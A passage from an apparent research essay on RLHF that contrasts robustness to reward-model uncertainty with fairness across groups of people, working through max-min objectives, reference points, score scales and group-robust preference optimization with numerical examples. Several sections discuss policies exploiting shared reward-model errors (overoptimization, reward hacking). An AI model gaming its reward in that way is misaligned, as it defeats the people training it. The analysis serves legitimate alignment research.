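Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified the problem for their robot in 2017. Rewards are relative, they argue, so a worst-case comparison needs a reference point. But the choice of reference point can determine the answer. If we measure every score as a lead over A, then A gets 0 under both reward functions, while B gets −0.4 under R₁ and C gets −1, so max-min selects A. It selects B if we measure from B, and C if we measure from C. For two actions, they show that a robot will choose the reference action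 unless the other one scores higher under every candidate reward function.

They tried three reference points: the robot's initial state, its average behaviour in training, and a quantity that summarises the rewards of all possible routes. Average training behaviour worked best in their simulation, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

For one person, the reference point can be the policy she already has. A positive worst-case score then means that she will do better than she does now under every remaining guess. Calibration is simpler for an ensemble that estimates a single reward, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) centres the members' scores near zero, much as Eisenstein and colleagues do. Calibrating guesses as different as R₁ and R₂ takes more care, because the reference should be worth the same to her under both. Receiving no comment might qualify, if it would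 disappoint her equally whichever kind of comment she wanted.

For groups, measuring gains from the current policy can preserve an existing inequality. Suppose the starting model gives the class an encouraging comment 80% of the time, a mixed one 10% of the time and a blunt one 10% of the time. The half of the students who want bluntness get 0.16 on average, and the other half get 0.86. Without a KL penalty, maximising the smallest gain over these scores produces a policy that is encouraging 70% of the time and mixed 30% of the time. Both halves gain 0.02, reaching 0.18 and 0.88, so the gap between them is still 0.7. Max-min on the original scores would give each half 0.6.

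The adjustment that Wang and colleagues make before taking the minimum subtracts

β · log E[exp(r(x, y) / β)]

from each reward, taking the average over the starting model's responses. If all of a group's rewards rise by the same constant, this term rises by the same amount and the constant cancels. The third reference point in *Inverse Reward Design* has the same mathematical form, with β equal to 1 and every route weighted equally. There it favours routes that compare well with the alternatives under every guess about one designer. In Wang and colleagues' method, it minimises the largest alignment gap, which is fair only if equal gaps are equally bad for the groups. The algebra can't establish that.

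Mukherjee and colleagues resolve the problem by restricting the reward functions to a bounded linear class, which they say makes comparisons between groups "well defined". In that class, a response whose features are all zero scores zero for every group. This convention makes the calculation possible, but a developer could add a fixed amount to each feature without changing any predicted choice, and this would shift different groups' scores by different amounts. An all-zero list of features also needn't correspond to anything people would recognise as equally good.

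Zhong and colleagues also use a bounded linear class, and they add the same constant to every party's reward to keep the values positive, as the Nash product requires. They warn that different constants can lead to different welfare-maximising policies. The constant makes no difference to max-min, because it raises every party's value equally. For the same reason, it can't correct a misalignment between the parties' zero points.

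Centring doesn't solve the problem for groups either. Suppose one group dislikes nearly every response in the dataset and another likes nearly all of them. Both can still choose between any two responses, and centring gives both an average score of about zero. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't have this free constant. A developer could ask each group whether each response is acceptable. The answers would give each group a meaningful zero, but the groups' scores would be comparable only if "acceptable" meant much the same to both.

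### Whether a unit of reward means the same to two people

Even with a shared zero, a lead of 1 may matter more to one group than to another, because people who choose more consistently get larger leads. Suppose two students want opposite comments and would lose equally from getting the wrong one. One labels carefully and picks her favourite 95% of the time, while the other is tired and picks hers 73% of the time. Fitting a reward model to each of them gives leads of about 3 and 1. If the developer centres the scores, the wrong comment scores −1.5 for the careful student and −0.5 for the tired one. If max-min must choose one of the two comments, it selects the careful student's favourite because she labelled more consistently, even though the choice matters just as much to the tired student.

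In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to measure the strength of preferences more directly. A choice between two responses shows which one a person prefers but not by how much, so they also use signals such as response time. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others overall, so comparing speeds between annotators can mislead. The method ranks comparisons only within similar sets, such as those from one annotator. In simulations where speeds differed across sets, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a standard reward model.

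This is good evidence that such signals can improve a reward model, but they don't make one person's scores comparable with another's. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of this kind identify a reward function up to a linear transformation. That leaves the zero and unit of the scale undetermined, and taking a minimum over groups requires both.

Different welfare rules depend on different parts of the scale. The table shows whether each change to the scores can alter the selected policy, ignoring any KL penalty and assuming all values stay positive.

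| Change to the scores | Average | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant for every group | No | Yes | No |
| Add a constant for one group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply one group's scores | Yes | No | Yes |

The earlier policies P, Q and R gave two groups values of (1.00, 0.20), (0.80, 0.36) and (0.45, 0.45). Adding a constant greater than 2.2 to every value changes the policy with the highest Nash product from Q to P. Multiplying only the second group's values by 5 changes the max-min policy from R to P, which serves that group worst. Rescaling the scores can therefore change which group max-min protects, even when people's preferences stay the same.

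Killian and colleagues show how much a max-min allocation can depend on the scale used to measure each group's value. In their example, a group that receives b units of a resource has a value of C(b + 1) if it is the first group and ε(b + 1) if it is the second, where C is very large and ε is very small. If C = 100, ε = 0.01 and there are two units to share, max-min gives both to the second group, leaving values of 100 and 0.03. Giving both to the first group would produce 300 and 0.01. Maximizing the Nash product, which multiplies the two groups' values, gives each group one unit whatever C and ε are.

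If these numbers measured the same health outcome for everyone, it would be hard to decide whether a tiny benefit to the worst-off group justifies a huge loss to the other. But if they came from separately fitted reward models, the huge difference might just reflect the models' units. Rawls avoids this problem by measuring everyone's position in the same primary goods, though one can still dispute whether equal amounts are worth the same to different people.

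In the short-story example, a shared benefit could serve as a unit for comparing R₁ and R₂. Suppose both include the value of having a plot error pointed out. For one author, the developer can assume that this value doesn't depend on whether she wants bluntness, and can ask her to confirm it. If the developer uses the same unit to compare two groups of students, they are claiming that the benefit is worth as much to one group as to the other. The students' choices between comments can't justify this interpersonal comparison, so the developer has to defend it on other grounds.

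## What goes wrong when one reading is taken for the other?

Some mix-ups are only a matter of wording, as when Killian and colleagues call a fairness objective "robust". The mistake is serious when a developer trains under one reading and then makes a claim that only the other could support. For example, a developer might train against an ensemble of reward models and claim that the model is fair to minorities, or train on the lowest group reward and claim that the model can't exploit errors in its reward models. Either claim can be false even when training works as designed.

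### What an ensemble learns about a minority

In the earlier pool of comparisons, an 80% majority chose encouragement nine times in ten, and a 20% minority chose bluntness just as often. The fitted reward model gave encouragement a lead of about 1.05. Suppose a developer trains five such models with different random seeds, and their leads range from 0.9 to 1.2. The minimum across the five also favours encouragement, because every model scores it above bluntness. The minority's own reward model would give bluntness a lead of 2.2, but all five models favour encouragement. Their spread reflects how precisely the data determine the pooled preference, not how much people disagree.

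A confidence set built from the same pool has this problem too, and more data makes it worse. A 95% interval for encouragement's lead runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 after 100 comparisons between the two comments, and from 1.00 to 1.09 after 10,000. If the set did contain the minority's reward function, pessimism would protect the minority, because the lowest value over the set could not exceed the minority's own value. We could then infer fairness from robustness, but pooled data will usually rule out the minority's reward function.

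In their experiment with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels. The same labels could have come from a population in which three quarters of people share the gold model's preferences and one quarter want the exact reverse, with a randomly chosen person judging each pair. The ensemble and its gain in gold score would be the same, but every rise in that score would hide a loss for the quarter who want the reverse.

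Existing reward models do fail to capture this kind of split. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections of comparisons in which several people had judged each pair of responses. They trained reward models both on the majority's choice and on every individual label. For one model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, the average difference in reward between the two responses was nearly as large when annotators were strongly split (1.34) as when they agreed on a winner (1.57). It was 0.86 when most of them called it a tie.

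Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small difference in reward could identify contested pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen contested pair above an uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5. Every standard reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including those trained on all the individual labels. These results directly support the hypothesis in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that RLHF reward models would be overconfident on value-laden judgements. That paper had tested only a text classifier on a single dataset.

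An ensemble can preserve a minority's view if its members learn from different people, because their spread then measures human disagreement. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained text classifiers to predict each annotator's labels separately. One version had a separate model for each annotator, and another had a shared model with a separate output layer for each. The data included 27,665 social-media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. However, the final prediction was the members' majority vote, which discards the minority's view. To protect a minority, a system needs both a reward model for that group and a rule that gives that model some influence.

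### Equal treatment by reward models that share an error

The opposite mistake is to assume that a policy with a high minimum score across groups must be safe from overoptimization. If all the groups' reward models share an error, taking the minimum does not remove it, just as in an ensemble. The policy can then raise every group's score by finding responses that all the models overrate. In the writing class, suppose both halves' reward models overrate long comments. A rambling comment that is really worth 0.1 to each half might score 0.8 with both models, and max-min would select it over the mixed comment, which scores 0.6. Both halves would fare equally badly, and comparing their scores would not reveal the error.

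When the groups' reward models start from the same pretrained model, they are likely to share errors of this kind, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models often overrate the same responses. Mukherjee and colleagues' method may increase the risk, because a mistake in the groups' shared features affects every group.

Some methods equalise scores between groups without having a separate reward model for each of them. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, want a policy that performs consistently on easy and hard data. Their method alternates between two steps:

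1. A classifier sorts the policy's responses into two groups so as to make the groups' average rewards as different as possible.
2. The policy then trains for a high average reward minus a penalty on the variance between the two groups.

Zheng and colleagues describe the result as robustness and fairness across groups, but their groups are clusters of responses, all scored by a single reward model. If that model overrates long answers, the policy can equalise the two groups' scores by writing long answers in both. A variance penalty can also reward the policy for lowering the better group's score, which maximising the minimum never does.

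The method also loosens the KL penalty for the harder group, to give the policy more room to improve there. This makes sense if the low scores come from difficult prompts, but if they come from a reward model that scores unfamiliar material poorly, it gives the policy more freedom where the scores are least reliable.

Zheng and colleagues report that their method generalises better than ordinary PPO on summarisation and general-assistant tasks, which is evidence for the consistency they wanted. The method does not identify whose interests are at stake, so "fairness" here can only mean even performance across kinds of data.

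### When disagreement counts as doubt

Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, notes that treating conflicting preferences as noise works well on tasks where people largely agree, but on other tasks it amounts to an unstated decision about whose preferences prevail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly describes the training loss as an implicit social choice rule, which combines people's preferences without discovering a uniquely correct reward.

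That decision can happen as early as data cleaning, when the original public release of HelpSteer2, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used, left out examples with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues put them back and found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's, even after setting aside cases where nobody's preference was more than slight.

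Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories, with some disagreements having several causes. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format was a factor in 20% and 32%, and an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, were a factor in 14% and 24%. Other categories covered artistic taste, technical level and whether or how the model should refuse. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotator error.

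That conclusion is evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but not every disagreement is a conflict between groups. One of their examples is a prompt that asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. One response introduces itself as a server and describes its strengths, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. The person who wrote the prompt presumably knows which they wanted, so asking them would settle it. The annotators' different answers here reflect uncertainty about one person's wishes. In contrast, a disagreement about how long a response should be could persist however much people were asked. The evidence about causes is limited because researchers inferred them by reading the responses, and when three of them labelled the same 50 examples from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate.

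*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, the 2026 method that measures the two kinds of spread separately, shows what can happen after the measurement. For each action it calculates the average estimated value μ, the standard deviation σ_m among an ensemble's estimates, and the standard deviation σ_h among human ratings. It then scores the action as

J = μ / (1 + λ(a·σ_m + b·σ_h))

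where λ, a and b set the strength of the penalties. The justification is an assumption that the learned reward is likely to be further from the true reward when either kind of spread is larger. If two groups want different things, there is no single true reward from which to measure that distance.

The penalty is reasonable when everybody is judging the same fact. The paper's main tests use ratings from three simulated annotators and small grids containing traps, which give the agent a tempting reward but lead it away from the real goal. On the largest grid, the agent visited traps 274 times with the method and about 4,290 times with a standard learning algorithm. The experimenters defined one correct objective, so an annotator who rates a trap highly is wrong, and disagreement is a useful warning. Disagreement about whether a medical answer gives the correct dose would justify similar caution.

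The same formula can block an improvement that harms nobody when it is applied to a difference in taste. Suppose every student in the writing class rates the current comment at 0.5, and a revised comment would raise half of them to 0.9 and leave the others at 0.5. The revised comment's ratings have an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If λb is 3 and the ensemble members agree, it scores 0.7/1.6, or about 0.44, which is below the current comment's 0.5, so the rule keeps the current comment. Max-min would rate the two comments equally, and its usual tie-breaking rule would choose the revision.

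The penalty discourages answers that please some people and upset others, so it might be defended as a crude form of fairness, but the standard deviation is the same whether a tenth of the class rates a comment 0.4 above everyone else or 0.4 below. A developer who worries that an answer could hurt those who object to it should give weight to their low ratings, not to the spread. Some developers do this for safety by having the model refuse whenever anybody thinks it should. They can defend that policy by pointing to the possible harm, without pretending that the people who wanted an answer were unsure what they wanted.

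Methods designed for diversity can make a related mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that they may still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in evaluation, where developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which human annotators disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed.

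They also examined the 50 prompts that their reward model predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. In 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model should comply or refuse. The benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. A developer who trained a model to refuse in such cases would see its score fall and might take that as a loss of ability.

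### Whether a model's uncertainty tracks human disagreement

Mixing up the two would do less damage in practice if models were always least certain where people disagreed. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested whether they are, using 142,658 online comments and the fraction of human raters who had called each one toxic. The main model tested was an inexpensive commercial one that returns probabilities instead of text. Yadav counted the quarter of comments with the most evenly divided raters as contested and checked whether the model's probability for them was closer to one half.

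The model's uncertainty identified contested comments with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. In a sample of ordinary comments, an average of only 49% of raters called a comment toxic when the model gave it a 0.97 probability of being toxic. A developer who used the model's confidence to find comments people disagree about would miss many of them.

The result varied between models. On 435 comments that Yadav ran through several systems, a general language model scored 0.58, while two specialised toxicity classifiers scored 0.75 and 0.77. Both classifiers had been trained on the same collection of comments, which probably helped them. So developers can't assume that a model's uncertainty will track disagreement, though it can when the model has been trained on data that record disagreement.

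Asking the inexpensive model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was obscene or threatening, gave a better signal. The average uncertainty of its answers identified contested comments with an AUROC of 0.75, but this fell to 0.52 on hate-speech data from another platform. Zhang and colleagues had some success training a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each response. It identified strongly contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Even a perfect variance estimate would show only that people were divided, not which people were on which side, so a developer couldn't use it to find the worst-off group.

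Yadav's second kind of uncertainty is the risk that an automatic decision will have bad consequences, which differs from doubt about a reward model. The warning against using one number for both purposes still applies. Yadav notes that when half the raters call a comment toxic, the split reflects a contested value judgement, not a 50% chance of an objective mistake. But some raters may have misread the comment, so we can't tell from the data how many splits reflect contested values.

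### Group labels and the conflict that remains

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use terms from both readings. They promise equitable performance across groups of people, and a footnote calls the possible mixtures of those groups an "uncertainty set". Whether this is more than loose wording depends on what their method does with the groups.

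The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Ramesh and colleagues add a label to each prompt that identifies the group, such as the person's country. For group g, the loss on a comparison is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₊ | x, g) / π_ref(y₊ | x, g)) − log(π(y₋ | x, g) / π_ref(y₋ | x, g))])

where y₊ is the response that the person chose and y₋ is the one they rejected. The loss is small when training has raised the probability of the chosen response by much more than that of the rejected one. The objective is to minimise the highest average loss of any group. Each step of the algorithm works as follows:

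1. Pick a group at random, in proportion to how many comparisons it supplied, and draw one of its comparisons.
2. Calculate the loss and increase the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with it. A correction for group size stops small groups from falling behind because the algorithm draws them less often.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce the loss on that comparison, taking a larger step if the group's weight is high.

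Groups that the policy has fitted badly so far therefore get more influence. Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps the highest group loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. The proof requires the loss to be convex, which it is when a developer trains only the final layer of the language model.

In simulations with two groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than standard training. It also beat a simpler correction that gives extra weight to small groups, especially when the groups differed in both size and preferences. To test it on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, taken from the same international survey that Srewa and colleagues used. Compared with the same training without group weights, a variant with a squared loss lowered the worst country's loss,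 improved the accuracy of its predictions and narrowed the gap between countries. Two countries gained most of the weight during training, both of them countries whose answers the model had predicted less well before the group weighting began.

The label in the prompt removes most of the conflict that a max-min objective usually has to resolve. A question labelled "Egypt" and the same question labelled "Japan" are different prompts, so the policy can answer them differently. The policy that is best for each label is then also best for the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues use this in their proof, which relies on the robust problem and the ordinary one having the same optimal policy. In the writing class, this would be like giving each student a separate comment, so nobody would have to settle for 0.6.

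The groups still compete, but only for the policy's limited capacity and for influence on the parameters they share. A country can have a high loss because the model knows little about it or because its data are hard to fit, even if no other country wants anything incompatible. Ramesh and colleagues say that their method offers no significant advantage when groups supply similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. Such groups could still want opposite things, but the labels would already have resolved that conflict. Ramesh and colleagues also suggest using the method with mathematics, physics and chemistry as the groups, which have no rival interests.

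A low loss is also not the same as a high benefit. Of the two students who want opposite comments, the careful one picks her favourite 95% of the time and the tired one picks hers 73% of the time. Even a perfect model would have an average loss of about 0.58 for the tired student, compared with about 0.20 for the careful student, whose choices are more predictable. Lowering the careful student's loss below 0.58 therefore doesn't improve the objective, and the policy reaches that level once its implied chance of her choosing her favourite is about 57%. Her consistency puts her at a disadvantage here, although it gave her an advantage under a max-min objective over rewards.

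The survey experiment also leaves out minority views within each country. The chosen response in every training comparison was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another option picked at random. Someone in Nigeria who disagreed with most Nigerians could affect the comparisons only by changing which answer was most popular.

So the experiment supports the claim that accuracy in predicting the leading opinion became more equal across five countries. The term "uncertainty set" is also accurate in a narrow sense, because the model's average loss on any mixture of the five countries' questions can't exceed its loss for the country where it does worst. That protects a developer who doesn't know which users will turn up. It would not protect anyone if the comparisons themselves were misleading. Ramesh and colleagues don't claim that it would, so their use of both vocabularies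 is mostly a matter of wording.

### What shared mathematics allows

One could object that the distinction makes little practical difference, because the same algorithm serves both aims, and the mathematics supports this. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses a max-min objective over possible reward functions to prevent reward hacking, and proves that swapping the maximum and minimum leaves the best policy unchanged. Wang and colleagues make the same kind of swap for groups of people.

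Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, develops the connection furthest, and also comes closest to naming the confusion. Robustness and fairness, he writes, "are not the same thing, but they are deeply related". He imagines someone who designs a society and then has to live in it as a person chosen by an adversary. The adversary picks weights for the members of the society, and the designer receives the weighted average of their welfare. Limiting the adversary's choice produces different welfare rules:

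| Weights the adversary may choose | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| Any weights | The minimum |
| One fixed set of weights | The weighted average |
| Any weights that give each group at least a fraction γ of its normal weight | γ × average + (1 − γ) × minimum |
| A fixed list of weights, assigned to groups in any order | A Gini rule, which gives the largest weight to the worst-off group |

The earlier policies P, Q and R give two groups values of (1.00, 0.20), (0.80, 0.36) and (0.45, 0.45). If the groups normally have equal weights and γ is 0.5, the policies score 0.40, 0.47 and 0.45, so this rule selects Q. The adversary can give the worse-off group at most 75% of the weight. That limit can express either doubt about the probabilities or priority for the worse off, and the same algorithm can find Q in both cases.

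A developer can reuse code, convergence proofs and methods for choosing weights from one reading in the other, but not the justification. Cousins points out that the max-min objective can be derived from principles of fairness that involve no uncertainty. The decisive principle is that, however much welfare is lost in moving it from a better-off group to a worse-off one, some size of transfer is always an improvement. A proof that the algorithm converges gives no reason to accept this principle.

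Sometimes, though, a robustness guarantee also provides a fairness guarantee. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) considers a developer who doesn't know which group anyone belongs to, but assumes that every group makes up at least a certain share of the population. The method, distributionally robust optimization, minimises the worst average loss over many possible reweightings of the data. For every group of at least that size, one of these reweightings puts all the weight on that group. The worst-case loss is therefore an upper bound on each group's loss, including groups that nobody has identified.

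In one example, a single estimate has to be close to two groups in different places, and the smaller group makes up 10% of the data. Minimising the average distance puts the estimate with the majority. The fairest estimate is halfway between the two groups. The robust method moves toward that point by leaving out people already close to the current estimate and fitting those who are far from it.

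The bound can be loose when the smallest group is tiny, because a group that does well on average may contain an equally small number of people with very high losses. The method can't distinguish those people from a neglected minority. With preference data, it could therefore give extra weight to annotators who misread the question.

Robustness supports a conclusion about fairness here because each person's loss measures how badly the model serves that person. If a developer applied the same method to scores from one reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons, the bound would still hold for those scores, but they would measure how well each response matched the pooled preference. An encouraging comment could then receive the lowest possible loss even for students who wanted bluntness.

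## Can one objective handle uncertainty and fairness together?

A developer who wants to treat groups fairly must first estimate what each group wants, and the estimates are usually worst for the smallest groups. One way to address both problems is to take two minimums, one over the groups and one over the reward functions consistent with each group's data. This gives a valid guarantee, but the two minimums merge into one, so training may prioritize the group with the least data instead of the worst-off group.

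### When the worst-off group is also the smallest

MaxMin-RLHF serves small minorities badly because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. The model's error shrinks roughly as 1/√N_u, where N_u is the number of comparisons from group u. If a 1% minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its model's error is about ten times the majority's. Training can therefore raise the minority's estimated reward without benefiting its members much.

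In the shared-feature method of Mukherjee and colleagues, group u's reward is

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

where B, which everyone's comparisons help to determine, combines the numbers in φ(x, y) into K shared features, and w_u gives the group's weights on them. In the film-review task K was 2, so the minority's own data had only to divide its weight between two features.

Under the stated bound, every group's error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the total number of comparisons. The bound must depend on each group supplying a reasonable share of the data, because if a group supplied no comparisons, its weights would remain unknown however many comparisons the other groups supplied.

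They tested the method on film reviews and grade-school mathematics. In this version of the film task, most people wanted concise reviews and the minority mainly wanted positive ones. In the mathematics task, the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted answers that work through guiding questions. The table gives the average score by the minority's standards.

| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared features |
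|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. The headline gain of up to 20% comes from mathematics with a 5% minority. With shared features, the policy beat the one trained on true rewards on 25.3% of prompts by the minority's standards, up from 4.9% with separate models. But at minority shares of 15% and 20%, separate models did better on both measures. Shared features may help a group with too little data, then limit the accuracy of its reward model once it has enough. The results don't fully fit this pattern, though, because separate models did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority.

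### A lower bound for every group

Better estimates still leave some error, and Zhong and colleagues carry that error into the choice of policy. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit all the parties' reward functions together, with shared features and separate weights for each party.
2. Build a confidence set Θ_m around the estimate for each party m, much as Zhu and colleagues do for a single reward function.
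3. For each policy, calculate the lowest value that any reward function in party m's set gives it: L_m(π) = min over θ in Θ_m of V_θ(π).
4. Choose the policy that gives the highest welfare when L_m(π) stands in for each party's value.

With M parties, the developer can choose among three welfare functions:

- average: (1/M) · Σ_m L_m(π)
- Nash: (Π_m L_m(π))^(1/M)
- egalitarian: min over m of L_m(π)

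The paper writes each of these as a minimum over all combinations of the parties' possible reward functions. The two versions are equal because welfare rises with each party's value and each party has a separate set of reward functions, so the worst combination consists of every party's own worst case.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every party's set contains that party's true reward function. Each party's true value is then at least its L_m(π), so the worst-off party gets at least the lowest of these bounds. That lowest bound supports claims about both error and fairness, provided the parties' scores are comparable.

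The chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best achievable welfare by at most an amount proportional to

C* · √[(r² + d · r² · log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n]

Here d is the number of features describing a response, r is the number of shared features, and n is the number of comparisons from each party. C* is large if any party's data provide little information about the responses that the best policy would give. The middle term comes from having to learn the shared features, and it falls as more parties contribute. The r² term doesn't fall, because each party has to supply enough comparisons to determine its own weights. If parties supply different amounts of data, n is the smallest number of comparisons from any party, so even a very large majority's data can't make up for having very little from a minority.

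The bound has the same form for all three welfare functions, so statistical difficulty is no reason for a developer to choose the minimum rather than the average or the Nash product. The developer has to base that choice on an argument about fairness.

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows which party supplied each comparison and that people answer truthfully. They also assume linear rewards and fix the parties' zero points by convention, as described earlier. The parties' preferences must vary enough to reveal all the shared features, and the developer must choose a policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt.

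They tried the method in a small simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses, which allow 729 such policies. Half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. Fitting the parties together came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each one separately, at every sample size from 150 to 3,000. Pooling everybody's comparisons left a large gap that more data did not close, even when each party had equal weight. The policies also beat pooling when judged by the worst-off party's value, but the team had trained them to maximise the Nash product. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about the effects of maximising the lowest of the lower bounds.

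### The two minimums become one

With egalitarian welfare, the objective contains a minimum over parties and a minimum over each party's possible reward functions:

min over m of min over θ in Θ_m of V_θ(π) = min over all pairs (m, θ) of V_θ(π)

On the right is a single list in which each entry pairs a group with a guess about its values. A group can have the lowest entry because it is badly off, or because the developer knows so little about it that a very low score is still possible.

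Suppose the current policy gives group 1 an estimated value of 0.6, give or take 0.05, and group 2 an estimated value of 0.7, give or take 0.3. Their lower bounds are 0.55 and 0.4. The developer can improve the policy by 0.1 for one of the groups. Helping group 1 leaves the lowest bound at 0.4, while helping group 2 raises it to 0.5, so the objective favours group 2, even though group 1 is estimated to be worse off. If we treat the ranges as 95% intervals of independent normal distributions, the chance that group 2 is actually worse off is about 26%.

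Training can also raise group 2's lower bound without raising its estimated value. The bound is the estimate minus a penalty for limited data, so the policy could raise the bound by switching to responses that group 2 has compared more often. If that changed the group's estimated value from 0.7 ± 0.3 to 0.6 ± 0.1, the lower bound would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 even though the estimate had fallen. People who had labelled few comparisons might then receive safe, familiar answers that they would probably like less.

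Developers usually choose a confidence level for statistical reasons, but here it also affects which group gets the next improvement. If the developer lowered the confidence level enough to shrink both intervals to less than 40% of their current width, group 1 would have the lower bound and get priority. With the normal distributions above, this happens below a confidence level of about 57%.

Different ways of adding pessimism can therefore favour different groups. Mukherjee and colleagues subtract a penalty that depends on the policy but is the same for every group. If the penalty is c, the two groups score 0.6 − c and 0.7 − c, so group 1 always scores lower. Zhong and colleagues give each party its own confidence set, so the order can change. Their sets all have the same radius, based on the smallest party's sample, and differ in width only because the parties compared different responses.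 Basing each radius on the group's own sample size would create larger differences in width between small and large groups.

### Whether to favour the group with less data

One reason to help group 2 is that it may have little data because the developer recruited few of its members, and it seems wrong to make them bear the risk of that decision. Under Buchak's principle about choosing for other people, we should also be cautious when we don't know their attitude to risk. On that view, a lower bound is a suitably cautious estimate of each group's position, and comparing lower bounds treats the groups alike.

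But the fairness argument for a max-min objective gives priority to people who are badly off, and a group isn't badly off just because it is poorly measured. Group 1 has a well-supported claim to the improvement, but the improvement goes to group 2, which is probably better off already. Using the lower bound also means considering only the worst possibility the data allow, and Buchak rejects complete caution as unreasonable. Favouring group 2 is easier to defend if a value of 0.4 would involve serious harm and the developer can't learn more.

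If the developer can collect more data, that is usually the better response. Quadrupling group 2's comparisons would roughly halve its interval, to ±0.15. If the estimate stayed at 0.7, its lower bound would rise to 0.55, equal to group 1's, and any further data would make group 1 the priority. Neither group would have to accept a worse policy in the meantime. This won't always work, since a small group may have few people to ask.

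Finding the worst-off group can take a lot of data. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the group with the highest entropy as the one with the lowest reward, where entropy measures how evenly a group's ideal policy spreads its probability over responses. They calculate that the number of comparisons needed to identify this group grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is a gap in entropy between groups, so halving Δ multiplies the number by 16. However, adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing its entropy, so this calculation depends on how the developer sets the zero point of each group's rewards.

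The developer could also average over the uncertainty, either by taking the lower of the two groups' estimates or by estimating the value for whichever group is really lower. The second method draws possible true values for both groups many times and averages the lower value from each draw. With the same normal distributions, that average is about 0.58.

| Rule | Score of the current policy | Whose small improvement counts |
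|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the lower bounds | 0.40 | Only group 2's |
| Lower of the estimates | 0.60 | Only group 1's |
| Expected value of the lower group | 0.58 | Group 1's with 74% of the weight, group 2's with 26% |

Under the last rule, an improvement for a group counts only in the draws where that group is lower. Each group's weight is therefore the probability that it is worse off, which gives group 2 some priority. But the developer needs probabilities to use this rule, and a confidence set doesn't provide them.

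Whichever rule the developer trains on, it makes sense to report each group's estimate and interval alongside the final score. A score of 0.4 could come from a group that the developer knows to be at 0.4 or from one at 0.7 ± 0.3. In the first case the group needs better answers, and in the second the developer mainly needs more comparisons.

### Before or after the uncertainty resolves

The second and third rules in the table take the minimum at different points. One averages over the uncertainty and then looks for the lowest group, while the other looks for the lowest group in every possible case and then averages. Gustafsson's gambles between Alice and Bob raised the same question about the difference principle. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, study the two methods formally, using the economists' terms ex ante (before the uncertainty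 resolves) and ex post (after it has). With probability p_s for state s and u(i, s) for what person i receives in it, the two rules are

ex ante: min over i of Σ_s p_s · u(i, s)

ex post: Σ_s p_s · min over i of u(i, s)

The example has two people, one of whom is exposed to bad luck such as illness or losing a job. The figures are money gained or lost.

| Policy | Person 1 with bad luck (30%) | Person 1 otherwise (70%) | Person 2 in either case |
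|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |

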